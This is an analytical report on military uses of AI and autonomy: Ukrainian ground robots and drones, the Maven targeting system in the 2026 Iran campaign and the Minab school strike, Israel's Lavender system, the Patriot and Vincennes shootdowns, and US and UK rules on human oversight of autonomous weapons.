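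Figures for robot losses are scattered. The head of Tencore, a manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. A platoon commander in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says the enemy destroys three or four in some weeks. As a rough indication of scale, Ukraine ordered about one new robot for every three missions in the first half of 2026. Many of those robots will enlarge the fleet instead of replacing losses, so the average robot should last longer than three missions. Even so, a force that copied Ukraine would have to budget for robots more like ammunition than like trucks.

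Most of these robots are remote-controlled, which makes them weak examples of teaming. They travel at up to 15 km/h on routes of 15–20 kilometres each way, so one delivery can occupy an operator for hours. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the robots do not drastically reduce the number of people a force needs, but that the operator survives if the robot is destroyed.

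In October 2026, a National Guard regiment tried a more autonomous version. *93% of route without operator* reports that a robot drove itself for all but 1.4 kilometres of a 20-kilometre supply route, after another robot had laser-scanned the route to build a 3D model. If each robot needed a person for only 7% of the trip, the fan-out formula would give about 14 robots per operator. One trip is too little evidence for that number, and shelling can change a road after the scan. The battalion's commander described a more modest goal of one "dispatcher" for several robots.

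The forecast has already come true for Ukraine by a strict definition of "fielded", since trained units use these robots in daily operations. But the experts were asking about American and British forces, whose ordinary units do not yet have anything comparable.

### Evacuation and combat

Robots evacuate far fewer people than the publicity suggests. They carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations at the front, according to Inshe TV's *Україна першою у світі вивела на фронт робота під керуванням ШІ* (2026). But the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now do all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. The brigade may use robots far more than other units do, or the 0.3% figure may also count evacuations further from the fighting.

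Evacuations by ground robot are slow and often fail. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, and survived a drone strike on the way. In another case, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh reached a soldier who had been stuck near their positions for 33 days. Bidochko considers those losses reasonable, because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground. UNIAN reports that some wounded soldiers refuse to travel by robot.

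Combat accounts for only about 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot missions. The best-known cases of robots in combat are a December 2024 assault near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, and the capture of a Russian position without infantry, which Zelensky announced in April 2026. People controlled the Lyptsi robots remotely. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position by itself for 45 days. It needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times, so soldiers were still exposed to danger, though less than if they had held the position themselves. RAND considers robots much better suited to support work than to the infantry's job.

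### Russian equivalents

Near the front, Russia relies heavily on two one-way attack drones, the Lancet and the cheaper Molniya. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports a Ukrainian count of 7,947 of these drones in one week, 91% of which Ukraine claimed to have shot down. Whether that loss rate is a failure for Russia depends on the drones' price. A basic Molniya costs about $1,500, so Russia would spend roughly $16,500 for each one that got through. A Lancet costs up to $68,000, which would bring the figure to as much as about $750,000. These estimates assume that Ukraine shoots down the same share of each type, and they exclude the cost of the defence.

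Russia also uses ground robots, but much less than Ukraine does. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, 20 of them with confirmed use in combat. The Lowy Institute reports that their use rose sharply in the winter of 2025 and that Russia is working on robots to carry and launch FPV drones. Ukraine's figures for how many Russian robots it has hit are inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the General Staff's separate total since 2022 is only 3,213. One count may include damaged robots or the same robot twice.

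### How units and makers shorten development

The Azov corps received Hornets with a range of 50 kilometres. Its own workshops changed the engines and radios and began testing the new version in early winter. After about a month of tests, the corps used it in combat in January or February 2026. By June, the corps could reach 250 kilometres. A normal programme would have started with a new requirement and a new contract.

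Several arrangements make this speed possible. Units spend their points in an online market, so a product that works quickly gets more orders. *Development of interceptor drones* reports that more than 100 companies train their software on images of aerial targets from real combat. Foreign companies can also learn from combat experience by visiting Ukraine. In 2022, Russian jamming defeated drones sent by the American company Skydio. Its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned to build a new model that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

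Units need some of this speed just to keep up with the enemy. The Azov officer said that equipment can become obsolete in three months as Russia jams new frequencies. In his view, a unit that receives drones without a workshop to modify them will not get the most out of them, and most American units have no such workshop.

### What would not carry over

FPV pilots usually work within about 10 kilometres of the target, and even the modified Hornets reach only 250 kilometres. A force in the western Pacific would need larger, more expensive machines to cover much greater distances, mostly over sea, and could not afford to lose as many. Ukraine's ground robots also benefit from a fairly static front, where they can repeat known routes and return to a nearby repair shop. Bidochko notes that an expeditionary force would have to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications.

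Wartime tolerance of failure is just as important. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received could not take off because of a fault. A peacetime force would probably send such a product back, and it would need permission to fly the drones that worked. Cheap parts are another condition. United24 Media puts the price of one guided FPV drone at $448. China has already banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine, and a country at war with China would have to find all of them elsewhere.

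Jajcay advised NATO armies against buying FPV drones. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and he could not remember a target beyond mortar range. A sortie cost about $500, compared with less than $100 for a mortar shell, though a mortar crew may need several shells. His argument is weaker for the guided drones of 2026, which hit trucks far beyond mortar range, but it still holds for the short-range work that most FPV drones do.

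### Counting results in wartime

Comparing guided with unguided drones does not isolate the effect of the software, because keen and capable units probably ask for new modules first and would have hit more targets anyway. Comparing 2026 with 2024 does not isolate it either, because Russian defences also changed. The claim that ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30% comes from a General Staff model, not from a comparison of units with and without them.

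Reports of successes also tend to be exaggerated. Inshe TV and UNIAN both said the October supply run was made without an operator, although a person had driven 7% of it. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) examines a Russian video of a reconnaissance drone that supposedly escaped 16 interceptors. The video probably combines several flights, and most clips stop just as the interceptor arrives. The points system also gives units an incentive to inflate trip counts, since splitting one load into two trips may earn them more.

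Reports of results often omit the number of attempts. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) reports that one special operations unit's robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. The unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many trips they made, so outsiders cannot calculate how often trips succeeded.

A brigade could get much better evidence without a laboratory. While it has fewer guidance modules than drones, it could assign the modules at random among similar crews and log every request, including those the crews decline. About 50 sorties with guidance and 50 without would usually be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 70% from Jajcay's 43%.

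## AI for targeting and planning in recent wars

American forces already have software that helps staffs choose targets, though they do not yet have most of the machines on the experts' lists for 2030. In 2026 they used the software in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. The quality of decisions made with it is much harder to judge than a drone's hit rate, because armed forces keep nearly all the relevant records secret and much of the public evidence comes from anonymous officials.

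### From sensor to approval

*What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, defines the term as the sequence for attacking a target, from detecting it to assessing the outcome. Targeting support software speeds up the steps between detection and the decision to attack. The Pentagon's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies.

Maven first gathers more than 150 inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, on a shared map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, compares it to "Google Earth for war", with white dots that have coordinates and a label such as friend or foe. Image-recognition algorithms search the images for objects that might matter, such as vehicles, and mark them for a person to look at.

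That person can turn a detection into a proposed target with a few clicks, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed in a public demonstration in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the system then proposed courses of action and helped the user find the best aircraft or other weapon for the attack. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven takes account of weapon stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. An officer then approves an option, asks for others or rejects the target.

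Some targets are newly detected, such as a missile launcher that a drone films for a few minutes. Others, such as a headquarters building, may be listed in a database for years before a war begins. Keeping the records of these targets up to date matters more than image recognition.

Each step also depends on the one before it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes the AI kill chain in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a series of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. If a record wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the software can assign it a rank and a weapon that would be right for a barracks. The officer at the end then sees a well-prepared proposal to attack the wrong building and needs an independent source of information to notice the error.

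### Maven's users and published figures

The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an experiment in flagging objects in drone footage. Google, the first main contractor, left after its employees protested. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the current system with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

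Palantir's first contract for Maven, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five of the 11 US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every combatant command was using it. That month the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record (a formal programme with stable funding) by the end of September. Maven meets even a strict definition of "fielded" because, unlike the uncrewed jets, it was in use at every command before it had a formal programme.

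Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports the best-known figure on staff numbers: in an exercise, 20 soldiers from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the workload of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical work, but weak evidence about decisions, because it compares how many targets the soldiers handled rather than how well they chose them. The stated goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, which Vision of Humanity converts to one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 soldiers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

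Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a far larger claim. In 2003, he said, 50 to 100 people planned about 1,000 targets in six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this means output per person per week rose 1,300 to 2,600 times. More probably, one person ran the last step on records that many others had prepared over the years, in which case the figure leaves out most of the labour.

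Published accuracy figures are old and less favorable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so these numbers probably understate what Maven can do now. They also cover only object identification. The Pentagon has published no score for analysts working with Maven, and the DASH experiments on AI planning left the same gap.

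### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a week, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, confirmed to Bloomberg that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that the tools did the initial screening of incoming data. Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

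The official account contains little else. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed.

Less is certain about the role of Claude, a general-purpose language model from the American company Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Newsmax describes a more modest role, in which Claude lets users question Maven in ordinary language. The difference matters because a language interface helps an officer find a record, while a ranking influences which records the officer looks at. None of these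 accounts includes a prompt, an answer or the number of suggestions the staff accepted.

Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, points out that hours before the strikes, after a dispute with Anthropic, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but that removing it would take months. By April, Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to replace it. Maven's record with one model would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would perform with the next.

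By official counts, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, 5,500 by 11 March and over 13,000 by 8 April. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. Nobody has published how many of the targets struck were proposed by Maven. If the Washington Post's figure of "hundreds" is right, many of the first day's targets may have come from lists that people had already drawn up.

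### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's investigation appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

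The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff loaded that record into Maven with other candidates, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings, which is hard to reconcile with that finding, so the public account of what the staff looked at is still incomplete.

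Reports differ on whether AI was to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former officials blamed people, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that officials cited in the New York Times thought AI was an unlikely cause. By September, officials from the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that identifying such problems was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

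Both accounts can be true. Nothing published suggests that an algorithm mistook a school for a naval base, and the wrong label came from a database that people maintained. But if the officials are right, some staff thought the software was doing a check that its maker says it was never supposed to do. That would be a failure of the human-machine team, and testing Maven alone would not have revealed it. It would also be close to the design gap that the National Academies committee warned about in 2022.

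Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. It might still have missed the problem with the Minab target, because it would have needed either newer images or access to the separate system that held the analyst's note.

Time was also short. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and Maven reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who look for risks to civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that Cooper confirmed Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. His spokesman denied to the Associated Press that only one person had the job, and ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from any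 such team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and one might not have caught the error.

Even at the later pace, a proper check would have been feasible. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of 500 targets a day, the work takes 250 hours, or 21 people on 12-hour shifts. A command that saves hundreds of planners by using software could assign 21 people to review. Ten people could spend about 14 minutes on each target, and one person could spend less than 90 seconds.

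United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and a separate attack in Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The published accounts do not link Maven to the error in Lamerd.

### Earlier strikes with Maven

Maven had been involved in a disputed strike before Minab, in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Drawing on Manson's book, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct. If the survivor is right, the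 mistake was inferring that the vehicle was a threat, which more accurate object recognition would not have prevented.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. Comparing harm before and after Maven's introduction cannot show that Maven caused the change, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time. The Pentagon still classifies how many strikes in Iraq and Syria used the algorithms. Airwars reports that in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in those two countries, the Pentagon said publicly for the first time that the algorithms had helped identify the targets of particular strikes.

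### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's systems in Gaza are the other main case, and the evidence about them is even weaker. It comes largely from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. According to The Conversation, the magazine reported that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings as possible targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its list reportedly contained 37,000 people (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*).

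Longreads (2024) quotes the most serious allegations. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

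The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, it replied that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions on targets.

That reply does not contradict the central allegation, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. At that rate, one person could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, but the reports do not establish that it did, or that the army attacked everyone listed. The content of the check is more damaging than its length, because confirming that a target is male catches a woman wrongly marked as a fighter but not a man with no real link to Hamas, which is the kind of error the sources describe.

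Several people who used the system make the same allegations, so an assessor should take them seriously. But the figures of 20 seconds and 10% are recollections, and no outsider has been able to check them against records. They also describe one period of one war, and Israel may have changed its procedures since.

### Decisions at high tempo

Targeting software is already in service in every American combatant command, and it will very probably be faster and more accurate by 2030. It is still unknown whether officers who use it choose targets better than officers who don't, and the answer matters more as the tempo of strikes rises. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 1,000 targets makes 10 mistakes and a force that strikes 13,000 makes 130. To keep the number of mistakes from rising in this example, the software would have to cut the error rate by a factor of 13.

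The war's disappointing result is not evidence that Maven chose targets badly, because staffs can pick valid targets in pursuit of a bad strategy. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that nine months after the first strikes Iran was still attacking American forces and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor, perhaps rightly, that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

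Better evidence exists, but it is classified. The Minab investigators could examine intelligence databases, targeting records, communications and computer logs, which suggests that much of what an assessor needs is already recorded.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The full Minab report | which checks the staff believed Maven was making, and why |
| The origin of each target | how many came from image recognition, from a language model or from older lists |
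| Logs of recommendations, with the decision and the time spent | how often people rejected or changed them, and whether they did so less in busy hours |
| Assessments after each strike, including rejected claims of civilian harm | how many targets were not what the staff thought |
| The same measures for campaigns before Maven | whether the software improved on older methods |
| Test results for the current version | whether the 2024 accuracy figures still apply |

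The Minab report looks unlikely to be published soon. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee, though that would not make it public. The Pentagon has also stopped issuing public reports on weapons tests (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). It usually cites operational security, which is a good reason to withhold how a sensor works but a weaker reason to withhold how often officers rejected a recommendation.

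A low rejection rate could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking. An independent panel could find out which by investigating a random sample of past targets from scratch, with images and records that the original staff did not use. The sample would have to be large. If the panel examined 300 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 130 wrong targets.

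## Human judgement: accident inquiries and oversight rules

Most records of how staffs used targeting software in 2026 are secret, but investigators have published detailed findings on three older accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The software in these weapons followed fixed rules rather than learning from data as newer AI does. But the crews had to decide quickly whether to trust the software's output, much as pilots and targeting officers will have to in 2030.

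### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve each shot. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

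The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the software's criteria, which were broad because they had to cover these missiles from all over the world. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, which a friendly transponder should answer automatically, but no answer came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

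The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the Tornado's label as its course changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats rather than those Iraq could pose, and had learned little about recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little information about other aircraft nearby.

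On 2 April another battery shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, the battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning that it should prepare to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had decided to shoot.

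The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a report on the Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board called for changes to software, displays and training so that operators would be more involved. It also criticised the transponder system, which had already performed poorly in exercises.

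The panel counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. Even a very accurate classifier would struggle with those proportions. Suppose the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4 false missiles

With nine real missiles, about 30% of the objects shown as missiles on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. The calculation is only illustrative, because many sorties never came near a Patriot, but it shows why a crew needs to know how common each kind of object is as well as how accurate the software is.

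### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser had Aegis, the US Navy's automated air-defence system. The captain, Will Rogers, believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. He ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

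Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's reports with the Aegis recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily within a civil air route and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members told the captain that it was descending and gaining speed. One of them had also read a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty thought the equipment reading transponder codes had stayed pointed at the airport and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

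Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was turning hard and firing at the gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. He also had recent reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

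Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway put more of the blame on the equipment, because Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew expecting an attack is less likely to question a report that seems to confirm it.

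The mistake was harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what others told him. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the display. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had much simpler equipment, but its captain, David Carlson, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He wrote in 1989 that his crew had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft and that F-14s were not known to be able to attack ships.

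### How two communities treated automation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown's CSET, compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, which does similar work and can also fire automatically. CSET found that the Army had encouraged crews to rely on the Patriot's automation, while the Navy treated Aegis as an extension of a crew that remained responsible for every shot. The study concludes that an organisation's training and habits can strengthen or weaken automation bias even when the technology is similar.

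Scharre describes how a Navy crew prepares its Aegis system before a mission. The crew writes rules, which sailors call doctrine, for how the system should respond to each kind of threat in that area. The crew can require approval for most targets and allow automatic fire only against, say, fast missiles coming directly at the ship. A separate switch blocks all firing. The captain has therefore made many of the important decisions before anything appears on the radar.

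The comparison is useful but does not prove that the Navy's culture prevents accidents. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, so any such culture either developed later or failed that day. A cruiser also has a senior captain and a large crew, while a Patriot battery may leave the decision to a junior officer. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have less time than a ship facing an aircraft. The Army could copy the Navy's training and written rules more easily than it could give each battery a senior officer and a large crew.

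John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation makes good training more important, because the crew is left with the work the software cannot do. He doubted that the Army had changed its training enough since 2003. If he is right, shortening courses for operators of uncrewed systems to save money may be a mistake.

### What the machine leaves to people

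People had several jobs in these accidents besides approving the shot.

| Role | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | missile criteria too broad for Iraq | automatic mode left on | rules allowed fire in self-defence against an apparent attacker |
| Approving | crew approved | nobody approved | captain approved |
| Interrupting | crew could have waited but had learned to fire early | nobody expected a launch | another captain saw no threat but did not step in |
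| Judging context | few enemy missiles, many friendly aircraft | few enemy missiles, many friendly aircraft | civil air route, scheduled flight |

People have the most time to think when they are setting limits. An officer could have narrowed the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles weeks before the invasion of Iraq, while the crew had only a minute to notice that the criteria were too wide. But limits cover only situations that someone foresaw, and nobody writing rules for the Vincennes would have planned for a track number being reused for a second aircraft.

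Judging context takes knowledge that the machine may not have. Somebody on the American or allied side knew or could have found out about the Tornado crew's return to base, the airline timetable and the walls around the school at Minab, but the person approving each attack did not have that information in time. Approval adds little if the approver sees only the data that the software has already used.

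Someone also has to be accountable for the result. After the Vincennes inquiry, Frank Carlucci, the US defense secretary, decided not to discipline anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. A force may reasonably decline to punish a crew who fired in good faith on bad information, but then someone has to be accountable for the display, the training or the database.

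### Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The main rule on them is a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012, and the latest known published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment here refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

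How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if an operator can watch and override it. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. An uncrewed jet is therefore semi-autonomous if it fires at the one radar its pilot has picked, but autonomous if the pilot tells it to destroy any radar of a certain type in the valley.

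Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. Before development, they check that the design allows human judgement, limits where and for how long the weapon can attack, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the displays, and whether engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

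The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they aim at objects and not people. Both kinds of weapon still go through the ordinary testing and legal reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons.

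Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the 2023 revision made the review workable without imposing major new limits. The revision added a flowchart and a working group that tells programme offices whether they need approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) was more critical, mainly of the waiver, and cited a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed senior review. The lack of reviews after seven years could mean that the Pentagon had built no weapon that needed one, or that the exemptions covered everything it did build.

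Outsiders cannot tell which weapons have gone through the review since. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific systems. Congress should know more, because the Pentagon must give the defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 and tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

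The Pentagon was due to update the directive by 3 September 2026. President Trump set the deadline on 5 June by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days and ordered a review every year after that. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the governing rule, and no replacement appears to have become public since. The defence committees may learn of a change before the public does, because the Pentagon must tell them within 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, which suggests that a new version is more likely to loosen the rules than to tighten them.

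Congress may set its own rule. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on AI. In October, GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which do work such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.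 The office that helps manage education on these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but the officials were describing their own work and had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

### British policy

Britain has no separate approval process like the American senior review. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The policy warns that requiring live supervision could needlessly restrict some systems, such as those that defend ships against very fast missiles.

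*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, is the Ministry of Defence's main set of instructions for putting this policy into practice. It applies to AI throughout defence, including office software, so it covers planning and targeting tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

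Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to check whether any new weapon would be legal to use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

JSP 936 clearly identifies who is responsible, but it does not specify how much time an operator must have to decide or how many machines one person may supervise. These limits would be hard to set in a general document, because the right ones for a minehunter would be wrong for a missile defence system. The project team therefore has to set them, and someone else has to check them.

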